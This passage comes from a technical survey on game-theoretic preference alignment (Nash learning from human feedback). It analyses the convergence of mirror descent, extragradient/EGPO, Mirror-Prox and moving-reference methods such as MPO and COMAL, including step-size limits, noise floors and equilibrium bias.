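which is exactly the plain update with step $\eta/(1+\eta\beta)$. A linear rate for magnetic mirror descent is therefore also a linear rate for the ideal update behind INPO.

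To prove it, compare the value of the maximized expression at $\pi_{t+1}$ and at $\pi^*_\beta$. The difference is exactly $(1+\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})$. The fixed-point equation for $\pi^*_\beta$ also implies that $V_\beta(\pi^*_\beta,\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$ for every policy $\pi$. Putting these together gives

$$\begin{aligned}(1+\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})={}&\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi^*_\beta)\\&+\eta\,(\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*_\beta)^\top P(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1}) .\end{aligned}$$

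Only the last term can slow convergence. It arises because the update responds to the old policy $\pi_t$, although the policy is moving to $\pi_{t+1}$. Let $a=\|\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*_\beta\|_1$ and $b=\|\pi_t-\pi_{t+1}\|_1$. Since no entry of $P$ exceeds $1/2$ in size, the last term is at most $\eta ab/2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the two negative divergences contribute at least

$$\frac{b^2}{2}+\frac{\eta\beta a^2}{2}\ge\sqrt{\eta\beta}\;ab .$$

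They cancel the harmful term whenever $\eta/2\le\sqrt{\eta\beta}$, that is, whenever $\eta\le4\beta$. In that case

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le(1+\eta\beta)^{-T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0) .$$

The condition $\eta\le4\beta$ is about six times stricter than the threshold in the three-response game because it covers every preference matrix. It still allows far fewer updates than the $1/T$ bounds require. At $\beta=0.1$, a step of 0.4 takes the policy from the reference to a divergence of 0.01 in about 160 updates, whereas the published bounds require 80,000 for Nash-MD and, with $C=1$, 320,000 for INPO. At $\beta=0.01$, the fixed-step count is about 21,000. These figures assume exact payoffs. With noisy estimates, a fixed step would keep adding noise to the policy, while a decaying step averages some of it out.

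### Faster rates when preferences are nearly transitive

The limit $4\beta$ allows for the worst case, in which preferences are as cyclic as possible. If a single score per response explained the payoffs exactly, with $P(y,y')=f(y)-f(y')$, changing the opponent's policy would shift all payoffs equally and leave the best response unchanged, so one best-response update would reach the equilibrium. This suggests that the step size should depend on how far preferences are from this form, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* makes the idea precise.

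The paper measures this distance with a seminorm,

$$\|P\|_\oplus=\inf_{g,f}\;\max_{y,y'}\left|P(y,y')-g(y)-f(y')\right|,$$

the largest error that remains after the best possible fit by a sum of one function of each response. It then analyzes a version of mirror descent with two moves per round. The opponent plays its exact best response to the current policy, and the policy takes a magnetic mirror-descent step against that response. The paper fixes the penalty at 1 and scales the payoffs instead. With a penalty $\beta$, its theorem allows steps up to

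$$\eta\le\frac{\beta}{\|P\|_\oplus^2}$$

and guarantees that the last policy's divergence shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta\beta$ per round. The condition $\eta\le4\beta$ has the same form, with the largest possible entry of $P$, namely $1/2$, in place of the seminorm.

For Bradley–Terry preferences the difference can be large. With three responses scored 1, 0.5 and 0, the largest entry of $P$ is 0.231, but the three entries are so close to score differences that $\|P\|_\oplus$ is only 0.0046. At $\beta=0.1$, a limit based on the largest entry would be about 1.9, and each round would shrink the divergence by a factor of about 1.2. The limit based on the seminorm is about 4,700, and the factor is about 470. The seminorm is not exactly zero because win probabilities are a nonlinear function of the score difference, so they do not add up along a chain of comparisons.

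In the three-response game, which is a pure cycle, no sum of functions fits better than zero, so $\|P\|_\oplus=1/2$ and the limit is still $4\beta$.

When $\|P\|_\oplus<\beta$, the paper proves that the penalty for moving away from the previous policy is unnecessary. Both players can then move directly to their best responses. Each round multiplies the total variation distance to equilibrium (half the $\ell_1$ distance) by at most $(\|P\|_\oplus/\beta)^2$, so the policy converges faster when preferences are closer to transitive.

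To use the larger step, a developer has to know the seminorm. Computing it exactly means solving a linear program over all pairs of responses. The paper offers an estimate that takes less computation, which is the largest absolute value of $P(x,y)+P(y,z)+P(z,x)$, the sum of the margins around a triangle, over all triples of responses. The seminorm lies between one third of this estimate and the full estimate. But the maximum is over every triple, so a sample of triples can miss the worst cycle and make an unsafe step look safe.

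The two-move update also behaves differently in the three-response game. The opponent's best response turns the error by a quarter turn, and the policy's response to that opponent turns it by another quarter. Together they make a half turn, which points straight back toward the equilibrium. The multiplier is the real number

$$\lambda=\frac{1-\eta/(12\beta)}{1+\eta\beta} .$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and the largest permitted step, 0.4, it is 0.64, compared with 0.97 for magnetic mirror descent at the same step. At $\beta=0.01$ and a step of 0.04 it is 0.67, so the weak penalty that made the one-move update so slow barely slows this one. The theorem guarantees only that the divergence shrinks by a factor of 1.0004 per round. However, each round now requires an exact best response, which can be computed with a single formula for a table of probabilities but takes a complete training run for a language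 model.

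## Extragradient updates: a trial step before the real one

Mirror descent spirals outward because each update responds to a policy that the update itself is about to replace. Extragradient methods correct for this by moving twice from the same starting point. They take a trial step, measure how each response fares against the trial policy, then return to the start and take the real step using those measurements. In the original game the two steps are

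$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_{t+1/2})(y)} .$$

In the three-response game with $\eta=0.5$ and starting policy $(0.500,0.250,0.250)$, the trial step is the earlier mirror-descent update, which leads to $(0.500,0.235,0.266)$. Mirror descent leaves the probability of $y_1$ almost unchanged, although it is too high, because $y_1$ breaks even against the starting policy. The trial policy gives $y_3$ more often than $y_2$, and $y_1$ loses to $y_3$, so $y_1$ has a margin of $-0.016$ against the trial policy. The real step therefore lowers the probability of $y_1$ to give $(0.497,0.236,0.267)$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ falls from 0.0566 to 0.0557, whereas stopping at the trial policy would have raised it to 0.0576.

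Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, introduced the trial step for a class of problems that includes zero-sum games. Korpelevich observed that, apart from degenerate cases, the ordinary gradient method does not converge on a matrix game for any step length. With the trial step, the last iterate converges if the step length is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. Each update then reduces the squared distance to every equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of the trial step. When the equilibrium is unique, convergence on matrix games is eventually linear, but the convergence factor depends on the payoff matrix and approaches 1 as the relevant part of that matrix becomes nearly singular.

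Korpelevich used additive steps, which can produce negative probabilities and so need a projection back onto the set of valid policies. Zhou and colleagues point out that this projection is intractable for neural networks. The multiplicative steps above always give valid probabilities, but their convergence needs a different proof.

### The implicit step behind the method

An ideal update would respond to the policy it is about to produce:

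$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_{t+1})(y)} .$$

To see why this helps, take logarithms and the inner product with $\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*$. The new policy ties with itself and cannot beat the equilibrium, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t) .$$

Every update that changes the policy brings it closer to equilibrium, whatever the step size. But $\pi_{t+1}$ appears on both sides of its own definition, so the update has no explicit formula.

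Nemirovski (2004), in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, showed that a few rounds of guessing approximate the implicit step well enough. Each round takes a guess $w$ for the new policy and computes the policy proportional to $\pi_t e^{\eta Pw}$, which becomes the next guess. In a preference game, changing the guess by an $\ell_1$ distance $d$ changes the result by at most $\eta d/2$. At $\eta=0.5$, each round therefore cuts the distance to the implicit step at least fourfold. If the first guess is $\pi_t$, one round gives the trial policy and two rounds give the extragradient update.

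Nemirovski proved that two rounds preserve the guarantee of the implicit step, up to a constant, as long as the step is not too large. The resulting method, Mirror-Prox, works with many measures of distance. The Euclidean distance gives Korpelevich's method and the KL divergence gives the multiplicative steps. For the original preference game, the theorem allows $\eta=\sqrt2$ and bounds the average of the trial policies by

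$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)\le\frac{\sqrt2\,D}{T},$$

where $D$ is again the logarithm of one over the smallest starting probability. From $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 200 updates, compared with 28,000 for mirror descent. Like the mirror-descent bound, however, it says nothing about the last policy.

In the three-response game, the effect on the last policy is visible in the multipliers. Let $\omega=\sqrt3\,\eta/6$, the size of the sideways push in one update. Successive rounds of guessing have the multipliers

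$$1,\qquad 1+i\omega,\qquad 1+i\omega-\omega^2,\qquad\ldots$$

which approach the multiplier of the implicit step, $1/(1-i\omega)$. The second entry is mirror descent and the third is extragradient. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so the new term $-\omega^2$ points straight back toward equilibrium. It outweighs the lengthening of about $\omega^2/2$ that the sideways push causes. At $\eta=0.5$ the modulus falls from 1.010 for mirror descent to 0.990 for extragradient, the same to three decimals as for the implicit step.

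This damping is proportional to the square of the step size. At $\eta=0.02$, it removes less than 0.002% of the error per update, so an extragradient method with very small steps loses most of its advantage.

### The predictive update and EGPO

The KL penalty adds a pull whose strength is proportional to the step itself. Cen and colleagues combined it with the trial step in what they call the predictive update. Using the geometric mixture $m_t\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$ from Nash-MD, the update for one policy is

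$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto m_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto m_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_{t+1/2})(y)} .$$

The original version has two players, each with its own policy, and uses an entropy bonus instead of a general reference policy. Zhou and colleagues use the same symmetry argument as SPO to drop one player. The resulting single-policy method, which allows any reference policy, is Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). Its trial step is a plain mirror-descent update in the regularized game. Its real step differs from that update and from Nash-MD only in using the trial policy as the opponent.

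Mirror-Prox applied to the regularized game would re-evaluate both the preferences and the slope of the penalty at the trial policy, whereas the predictive update re-evaluates only the preferences. Cen and colleagues chose this for its shorter formula and cleaner analysis. It makes little difference in the three-response game, where the moduli at $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ are 0.941 for Mirror-Prox and 0.939 for the predictive update.

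With a uniform reference, the multiplier of EGPO in that game is

$$\lambda=(1-\eta\beta)(1+i\omega)-\omega^2 .$$

At a step of 0.5, the moduli of the three updates are:

| | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | 0.961 | 1.005 |
| EGPO | 0.939 | 0.985 |
| Implicit step | 0.940 | 0.985 |

The trial step matters more when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.01$, plain mirror descent spirals outward, while EGPO reduces the error tenfold in about 150 updates. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with exact updates on random preference matrices, EGPO's advantage was also largest at $\beta=0.01$.

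These multipliers apply to small errors near equilibrium. The step of 0.5 exceeds the maximum of 0.14 that EGPO's convergence theorem allows for three responses and $\beta=0.1$.

### Why the error shrinks at every update

The main result of Zhou and colleagues for exact updates is that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0)\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \eta\le\frac{1}{\beta+2|Y|+1},$$

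where $|Y|$ is the number of responses. This is linear convergence of the last policy. The proof starts from the logarithm of the real step and uses the fixed-point equation to replace the reference with the equilibrium:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\pi_t-\eta\beta\log\pi^*_\beta=\eta P(\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi^*_\beta)+c .$$

Take the inner product with $\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi^*_\beta$. The right-hand side vanishes because $P$ is skew-symmetric, and the left-hand side rearranges into

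$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})={}&(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)-(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_t)\\&-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi^*_\beta)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_{t+1}) .\end{aligned}$$

The first term on the right gives the theorem's rate, and the next two can only lower the bound. The last term measures how poorly the trial policy predicts the new one. For the implicit step, the prediction is exact, so this term is zero and the rate holds for every step size up to $1/\beta$, as Cen and colleagues prove. At $\eta=1/\beta$, the implicit step would reach the equilibrium in one update.

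For EGPO the prediction error is small because the trial and real steps start from the same mixture and differ only in their opponent. Subtracting one step from the other gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_{t+1})=\eta\,(\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi_{t+1})^\top P(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1/2})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_{t+1/2}) .$$

The first term on the right is the product of two distances, from the old policy to the trial policy and from the trial policy to the new one. The two divergences with minus signs, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_t)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_{t+1/2})$, grow with the squares of these distances. If $\eta$ is small enough, the divergences cancel the product, and only the factor $1-\eta\beta$ remains.

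### Bounds in the other direction and for the duality gap

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi)$ is large when the trained policy rarely gives a response that the equilibrium gives often. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$, is large when the policy often gives a response that the equilibrium almost never does. A small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. Zhou and colleagues bound the reverse direction by

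$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi^*_\beta)\le\frac{2}{\eta\beta}\,(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0) .$$

The proof above directly gives such a bound for the trial policies, because the helpful term $\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi^*_\beta)$ cannot exceed the starting divergence. The bound for the real policies requires a further argument. The additional factor $2/(\eta\beta)$ leaves the rate unchanged but increases the number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy. With three responses, $\beta=0.1$ and the largest permitted step, the factor is about 142 and adds about 350 updates.

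Both directions enter the duality gap of the regularized game. The bound for the last policy is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\beta(\pi_T)\le\left(\frac{2|Y|^2}{\beta}+\frac4\eta\right)(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0) .$$

The theory of Nash-MD is harder to compare, partly because its theorem covers only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)$. Zhou and colleagues note that their argument for the gap also needs the reverse divergence.

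Cen and colleagues also bound the largest error in the log-probability of any single response, which shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\eta\beta)^{T/2}$ up to constants. When this error is small, no response's probability can be wrong by a large factor. A small divergence doesn't guarantee this for very rare responses, because it averages over responses.

### Does the step have to shrink with the number of responses?

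The convergence rate depends heavily on the number of possible responses, $|Y|$, because the step size can be at most $1/(\beta+2|Y|+1)$. At $\beta=0.1$, reducing the bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)$ by a factor of 1,000 takes about 490 updates for 3 responses and about 1.4 million for 10,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token responses, and the largest permitted step would be around $10^{-500}$.

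Cen and colleagues have a much weaker condition on the step size for the two-player version of the same update. Their limit is $1/(\beta + 2m)$, where $m$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in the payoff matrix. For a preference matrix, $m$ is at most $1/2$, so any step up to $1/(1+\beta)$ is allowed, or 0.91 at $\beta=0.1$. With that step, the thousandfold reduction takes 73 updates for any number of responses. A step of 0.5 is within the limit, so the three-response example converges from any starting policy that gives every response positive probability, not just from those near equilibrium.

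The difference comes from one inequality. To bound the product in the prediction error, Zhou and colleagues multiply the two $\ell_1$ distances by a norm of the matrix that can be as large as $|Y|$. The largest entry is enough. Let $a=\|\pi_{t+1}-\pi_{t+1/2}\|_1$ and $b=\|\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi_t\|_1$. The product is then at most $\eta ab/2$, and by Pinsker's inequality the two divergences contribute at least

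$$\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{(1-\eta\beta)\,b^2}{2}\ge\sqrt{1-\eta\beta}\;ab .$$

They cancel the product whenever $\eta/2\le\sqrt{1-\eta\beta}$, which is the same as

$$\eta\le2\left(\sqrt{1+\beta^2}-\beta\right).$$

This limit is 1.81 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.98 at $\beta=0.01$. It holds for any reference policy and any number of responses, so the dependence on $|Y|$ is unnecessary for exact updates. The same correction replaces the term $2|Y|^2/\beta$ in the duality gap bound with $1/(2\beta)$.

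Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, reach a similar conclusion for a close relative of EGPO. Their method, Nash Mirror Prox, keeps the KL penalty whole in both steps, as magnetic mirror descent does in its single step. For $\beta\le1/2$, their theorem allows a step of up to 2 and gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le\frac{(1+\eta\beta)^{-T}}{2\beta},$$

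again without $|Y|$.

With larger steps, the number of updates grows more slowly as the penalty weakens. Magnetic mirror descent has a proven step-size limit of $4\beta$, so its error shrinks by a fraction of about $4\beta^2$ per update. EGPO can keep its step near 1, which gives a fraction of about $\beta$. With its step at the limit $1/(1+\beta)$, EGPO takes about 65 updates to go from the reference to a divergence of 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$, and about 860 at $\beta=0.01$. Magnetic mirror descent takes about 160 and 21,000.

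An exact update still requires the margin of every response, so the computation per update grows with $|Y|$. A convergence rate that doesn't depend on $|Y|$ therefore doesn't make the exact algorithm practical for language models.

### Noisy preference estimates

With real comparisons, each update has only an estimate of $P\pi$. Zhou and colleagues assume that the error in each entry averages zero, is independent across responses, and is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, which means that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with that variance. With the same step limit as before, the expected divergence satisfies

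$$\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\right]\le(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0)+\frac{4\sigma^2\log(3|Y|)}{\beta} .$$

The rate is unchanged, but the bound now levels off at a floor proportional to the noise variance. Noise adds at most $4\eta\sigma^2\log(3|Y|)$ to the divergence at each update, while the penalty removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the accumulated divergence, and the floor is where the two balance. For the reverse divergence, the floor is higher, at $8\sigma^2\log(3|Y|)/(\eta\beta^2)$.

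Lowering this floor requires larger batches of comparisons, because the estimates must be more accurate. If each entry of $P\pi$ is the average of $n$ independent comparisons, $\sigma^2$ is $1/(4n)$ and the floor is $\log(3|Y|)/(n\beta)$. With three responses and $\beta=0.1$, a floor of 0.01 requires about 2,200 comparisons per entry, or 13,000 per update, and a floor of 0.001 requires ten times as many. Tiapkin and colleagues find a similar requirement for Nash Mirror Prox when each step is approximated by stochastic gradient descent. The batch size in their guarantee grows as the inverse square of the error allowed in that step, up to logarithmic factors.

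Smaller steps can also reduce the effect of noise, although the published floor for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)$ doesn't depend on the step. The proof splits the product of the noise and the distance $a$ into two squares in a way that loses a factor of $\eta$. A different split leaves $a^2/4$ to be cancelled by the divergences and charges only $8\eta^2\sigma^2\log(3|Y|)$ to the noise. For $\eta\le1$ and $\beta\le1/2$ this lowers the floor to

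$$\frac{8\eta\,\sigma^2\log(3|Y|)}{\beta} .$$

With 100 comparisons per entry, three responses and $\beta=0.1$, the published bound levels off at 0.22, whereas this one reaches 0.01 at a step of about 0.023. A developer can therefore shrink the step instead of enlarging the batch, but convergence is no longer linear if the step keeps shrinking. Mirror-Prox behaves similarly under noise. *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm* (Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel, 2008) obtains optimal rates from noisy observations by choosing suitable step sizes.

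### Two preference evaluations per update

EGPO evaluates preferences twice per update, once against the current policy and once against the trial policy, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Tiapkin and colleagues account for the same doubling in their rate for Nash Mirror Prox, $(1+2\beta)^{-N/2}$, where $N$ is the number of evaluations rather than updates. An evaluation here means a full set of margins, not a single comparison.

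At the same small step size, the second evaluation may not be worth the extra computation. In the three-response game with $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, EGPO's modulus is 0.939 per update, or 0.969 per evaluation, slightly worse than the 0.961 of plain mirror descent. EGPO's advantage is that the trial step makes larger steps safe. At a step size of 1.8, within the limit derived above, EGPO reduces a small error tenfold in about 13 evaluations at $\beta=0.1$ and 35 at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 41 and 3,800 for plain mirror descent with its best fixed step size.

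## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game: small penalties and moving reference policies

Extragradient updates converge quickly to the equilibrium of the regularized game. The equilibrium policy can still lose to some opponents in the original game, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. A developer who wants the original game's equilibrium can make the penalty very small, or keep the penalty and move the reference policy during training.

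### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

The fixed-point equation gives the bias exactly. Solved for the margins, it reads

$$(P\pi^*_\beta)(y)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-c\right].$$

Averaging both sides over $\pi^*_\beta$ makes the left-hand side zero, so $c$ must equal $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The duality gap in the original game is twice the largest margin:

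$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^*_\beta)=2\beta\left[\max_y\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

With a uniform reference, no probability can grow by more than a factor of $|Y|$, so the gap is at most $2\beta\log|Y|$. For a general reference, the bound is $2\beta\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability. Zhou and colleagues derive the uniform bound by comparing payoffs with and without the penalty.

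A uniform reference causes no bias in the three-response game, but the reference $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ does:

| $\beta$ | Regularized equilibrium | Gap in the original game | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.458, 0.221, 0.321) | 0.237 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | (0.350, 0.284, 0.366) | 0.066 | 0.277 |
| 0.01 | (0.334, 0.329, 0.338) | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The bias is roughly a fifth of the bound, and it doesn't always favor the same response as the reference. At $\beta=0.1$ the most common response is $y_3$, because the reference makes $y_1$ more common and $y_3$ beats $y_1$.

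Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, measured the same effect in a three-card version of poker and several small matrix games. Fixed reference policies that were not equilibria left duality gaps of 0.08 to 0.25.

### A small fixed penalty

To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, Zhou and colleagues run EGPO with a uniform reference and

$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{4\log|Y|}.$$

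The bias then uses up at most half of $\varepsilon$, which leaves the other half for incomplete convergence. A short way to count the updates is to add the bias to the earlier bound on the gap in terms of the divergence:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le2\beta\log|Y|+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi)} .$$

EGPO removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the divergence at each update, so it needs about

$$T\approx\frac{4\log|Y|}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{8\log|Y|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

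updates, which is of order $1/\varepsilon$ up to logarithms. With three responses, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a step near 1, this is about 5,000 updates.

Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO as the only method with a finite-time guarantee of this kind for the last policy in the original game. They leave open whether Nash-MD has one, but the bound above needs only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi)$, which the theorem for Nash-MD controls. Nash-MD therefore also has a guarantee, of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Magnetic mirror descent with a step of $4\beta$ has one of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms, though EGPO is faster than both.

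For language models, even EGPO needs a very large number of updates. With responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\log|Y|$ is about 11,500. A gap of 0.01, where no opponent wins more than 50.5% of the time, then requires $\beta\approx2.2\times10^{-7}$. Each EGPO update removes about one part in 4.6 million of the divergence, so reaching this gap takes roughly 95 million updates. Magnetic mirror descent needs about 110 trillion.

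These counts use a step near 1, as the condition derived in the previous section allows, instead of EGPO's published limit, which shrinks as $|Y|$ grows. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* gives EGPO's limit as $1/(\beta+3)$, which, like the derived condition, has no factor of $|Y|$.

The theorem also assumes exact updates, and a tiny penalty makes noise far more harmful. The published noise floor is proportional to $1/\beta$. Reducing it to the accuracy needed here would require estimating each entry of $P\pi$ from about $4\times10^{15}$ comparisons. The uniform reference is also a problem, since training would have to start from a uniform policy over token sequences, which produces gibberish, instead of from the fine-tuned model.

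### Moving the reference

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) and *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) keep a moderate penalty and change the reference policy. Both methods start with the fine-tuned model as the reference $\pi_0$. At each outer step, they solve the regularized game with reference $\pi_n$ and make the solution $\pi_{n+1}$ the new reference. The updates that solve each regularized game form the inner loop.

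An exact outer step satisfies

$$\log\pi_{n+1}=\log\pi_n+\frac{P\pi_{n+1}}{\beta}+c ,$$

which is the implicit step from the previous section with $\eta=1/\beta$. Each outer step that changes the policy therefore lowers the divergence to any equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the original game. In exact form,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{n+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_n)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n+1}\|\pi_n)-\frac{\pi^{*\top}P\pi_{n+1}}{\beta}.$$

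The last term never increases the divergence, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Liu and colleagues point out that the divergence falls for every $\beta>0$, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink over time and can change from one step to the next.

In the three-response game with $\beta=0.1$ and the reference $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$, the first outer step gives the policy in the table above, with a gap of 0.066. Training with a fixed reference would end there. Two more outer steps lower the gap to 0.029 and then 0.005.

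Near equilibrium, each outer step multiplies the error by $1/\sqrt{1+1/(12\beta^2)}$, which is 0.33 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.87 at $\beta=0.5$. A weaker penalty reduces the number of outer steps but makes each inner game slower to solve. MPO solves the inner game with magnetic mirror descent, and COMAL uses plain mirror descent on the regularized game. COMAL's inner-loop theorem allows a step size $\eta$ of up to $\beta/(\beta^2+\tfrac12)$, and each update multiplies the divergence by $1-\eta\beta/2$. At $\beta=0.1$, a thousandfold reduction takes about 700 updates with the largest allowed step. Both papers note that other solvers would work, so EGPO could solve the inner game instead.

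If the original game has many equilibria, the starting reference influences which one the method reaches. Suppose at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Then every response ties with every equilibrium, and the last term of the identity is zero for every equilibrium. Each outer step therefore lowers the divergence to every equilibrium by the same amount, so the equilibrium nearest to $\pi_0$ stays nearest, and the method approaches it.

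Leal used this effect deliberately in the small games. When the moving reference started at a chosen equilibrium, the final policy missed the requested probability by 0.007 on average, with a median gap of $5\times10^{-5}$. In one game, however, the requested probability was 0.32 and the policy ended near 0.19, at a different equilibrium.

### How long the inner loop has to run

In practice the inner loop stops before it reaches the exact solution. If the resulting policy's log-probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ on every response, the divergence to $\pi^*$ can be up to $\delta$ higher than after an exact step. A round is guaranteed to make progress only if $\delta$ is smaller than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n+1}\|\pi_n)$. Successive solutions get closer together as the method converges, so later rounds need more accurate inner solutions.

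Stopping each round much too early makes the policy diverge. If the reference moves after every update of magnetic mirror descent, it is always the same as the current policy, so the two penalties merge and the method becomes ordinary mirror descent in the original game, which spirals outward. In the three-response game with $\beta=0.1$ and a step of 0.4, a small error grows by about 2% per round if the reference moves every 5 updates, but shrinks by 23% per round if it moves every 20. The policy spirals inward only if each round has at least 10 updates.

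MPO moves its reference after a preset number of updates because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium. The proof for this schedule lets the number of updates per round go to infinity, so a developer can't use it to work out how many are enough.

MPO's implementation departs from its theory in another way. It draws the opponent's responses from the reference policy, which stays fixed for the whole round, and so needs only one additional model in memory. But the policy then has a fixed opponent, and the inner loop approaches a best response instead of an equilibrium:

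$$\pi_{n+1}(y)\propto\pi_n(y)\,e^{(P\pi_n)(y)/\beta}.$$

This is mirror descent in the original game with step size $1/\beta$. Stopping the inner loop early gives the same update with a smaller step. With exact updates, this version spirals outward in the three-response game for any penalty and any number of inner updates. At $\beta=0.1$, a small error roughly triples in each completed round. The convergence theorems cover only the version whose opponent is the current policy. The divergence may be mild in the paper's language-model runs, which last three or four rounds, and it matters less when preferences are nearly transitive.

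### Does MPO have a rate?

Later papers disagree about how fast MPO reaches the original equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues list its convergence as asymptotic, meaning that the policy eventually converges but with no bound on how long it takes. Chen and colleagues list order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the last policy. The MPO paper contains a matching theorem for each entry.

The main theorem is asymptotic, and its proof works by contradiction. If the divergence leveled off above zero, every outer step would still lower it by at least some fixed amount, and enough steps would make it negative. The proof doesn't establish how large that amount is, so it gives no convergence rate. The proof also has a gap, because in games with ties the amount can be zero at policies that give some response zero probability. COMAL avoids this gap by assuming an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every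 response the starting model can produce. Its theorem gives no rate either, and Tiapkin and colleagues describe its convergence as asymptotic.

A theorem in MPO's appendix bounds the gap at order $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ outer steps, even when the inner problems are solved only approximately, so reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes at most order $1/\varepsilon^2$ outer steps. The total number of updates is higher because the inner loops must become more accurate as $N$ grows. The bound's constants also depend on the game, and the proof replaces the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance. The entry for MPO with a KL penalty, the version used to train language models, is therefore "asymptotic".

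The KL version is harder to analyze because of rare responses. By the bias formula, the gap after an outer step depends on the largest log-ratio $\log(\pi_{n+1}(y)/\pi_n(y))$. A very rare response that beats the policy can multiply its probability many times over in one round while adding almost nothing to the divergence between the two policies. The average of the outer solutions is easier to bound. Each margin $(P\pi_{n+1})(y)$ is at most $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and the log-ratios cancel in a sum over rounds, so

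$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_N)\le\frac{2\beta}{N}\log\frac{1}{\min_y\pi_0(y)} .$$

This is a rate of $1/N$, but using it means keeping all $N$ models.

### Which equilibrium to seek

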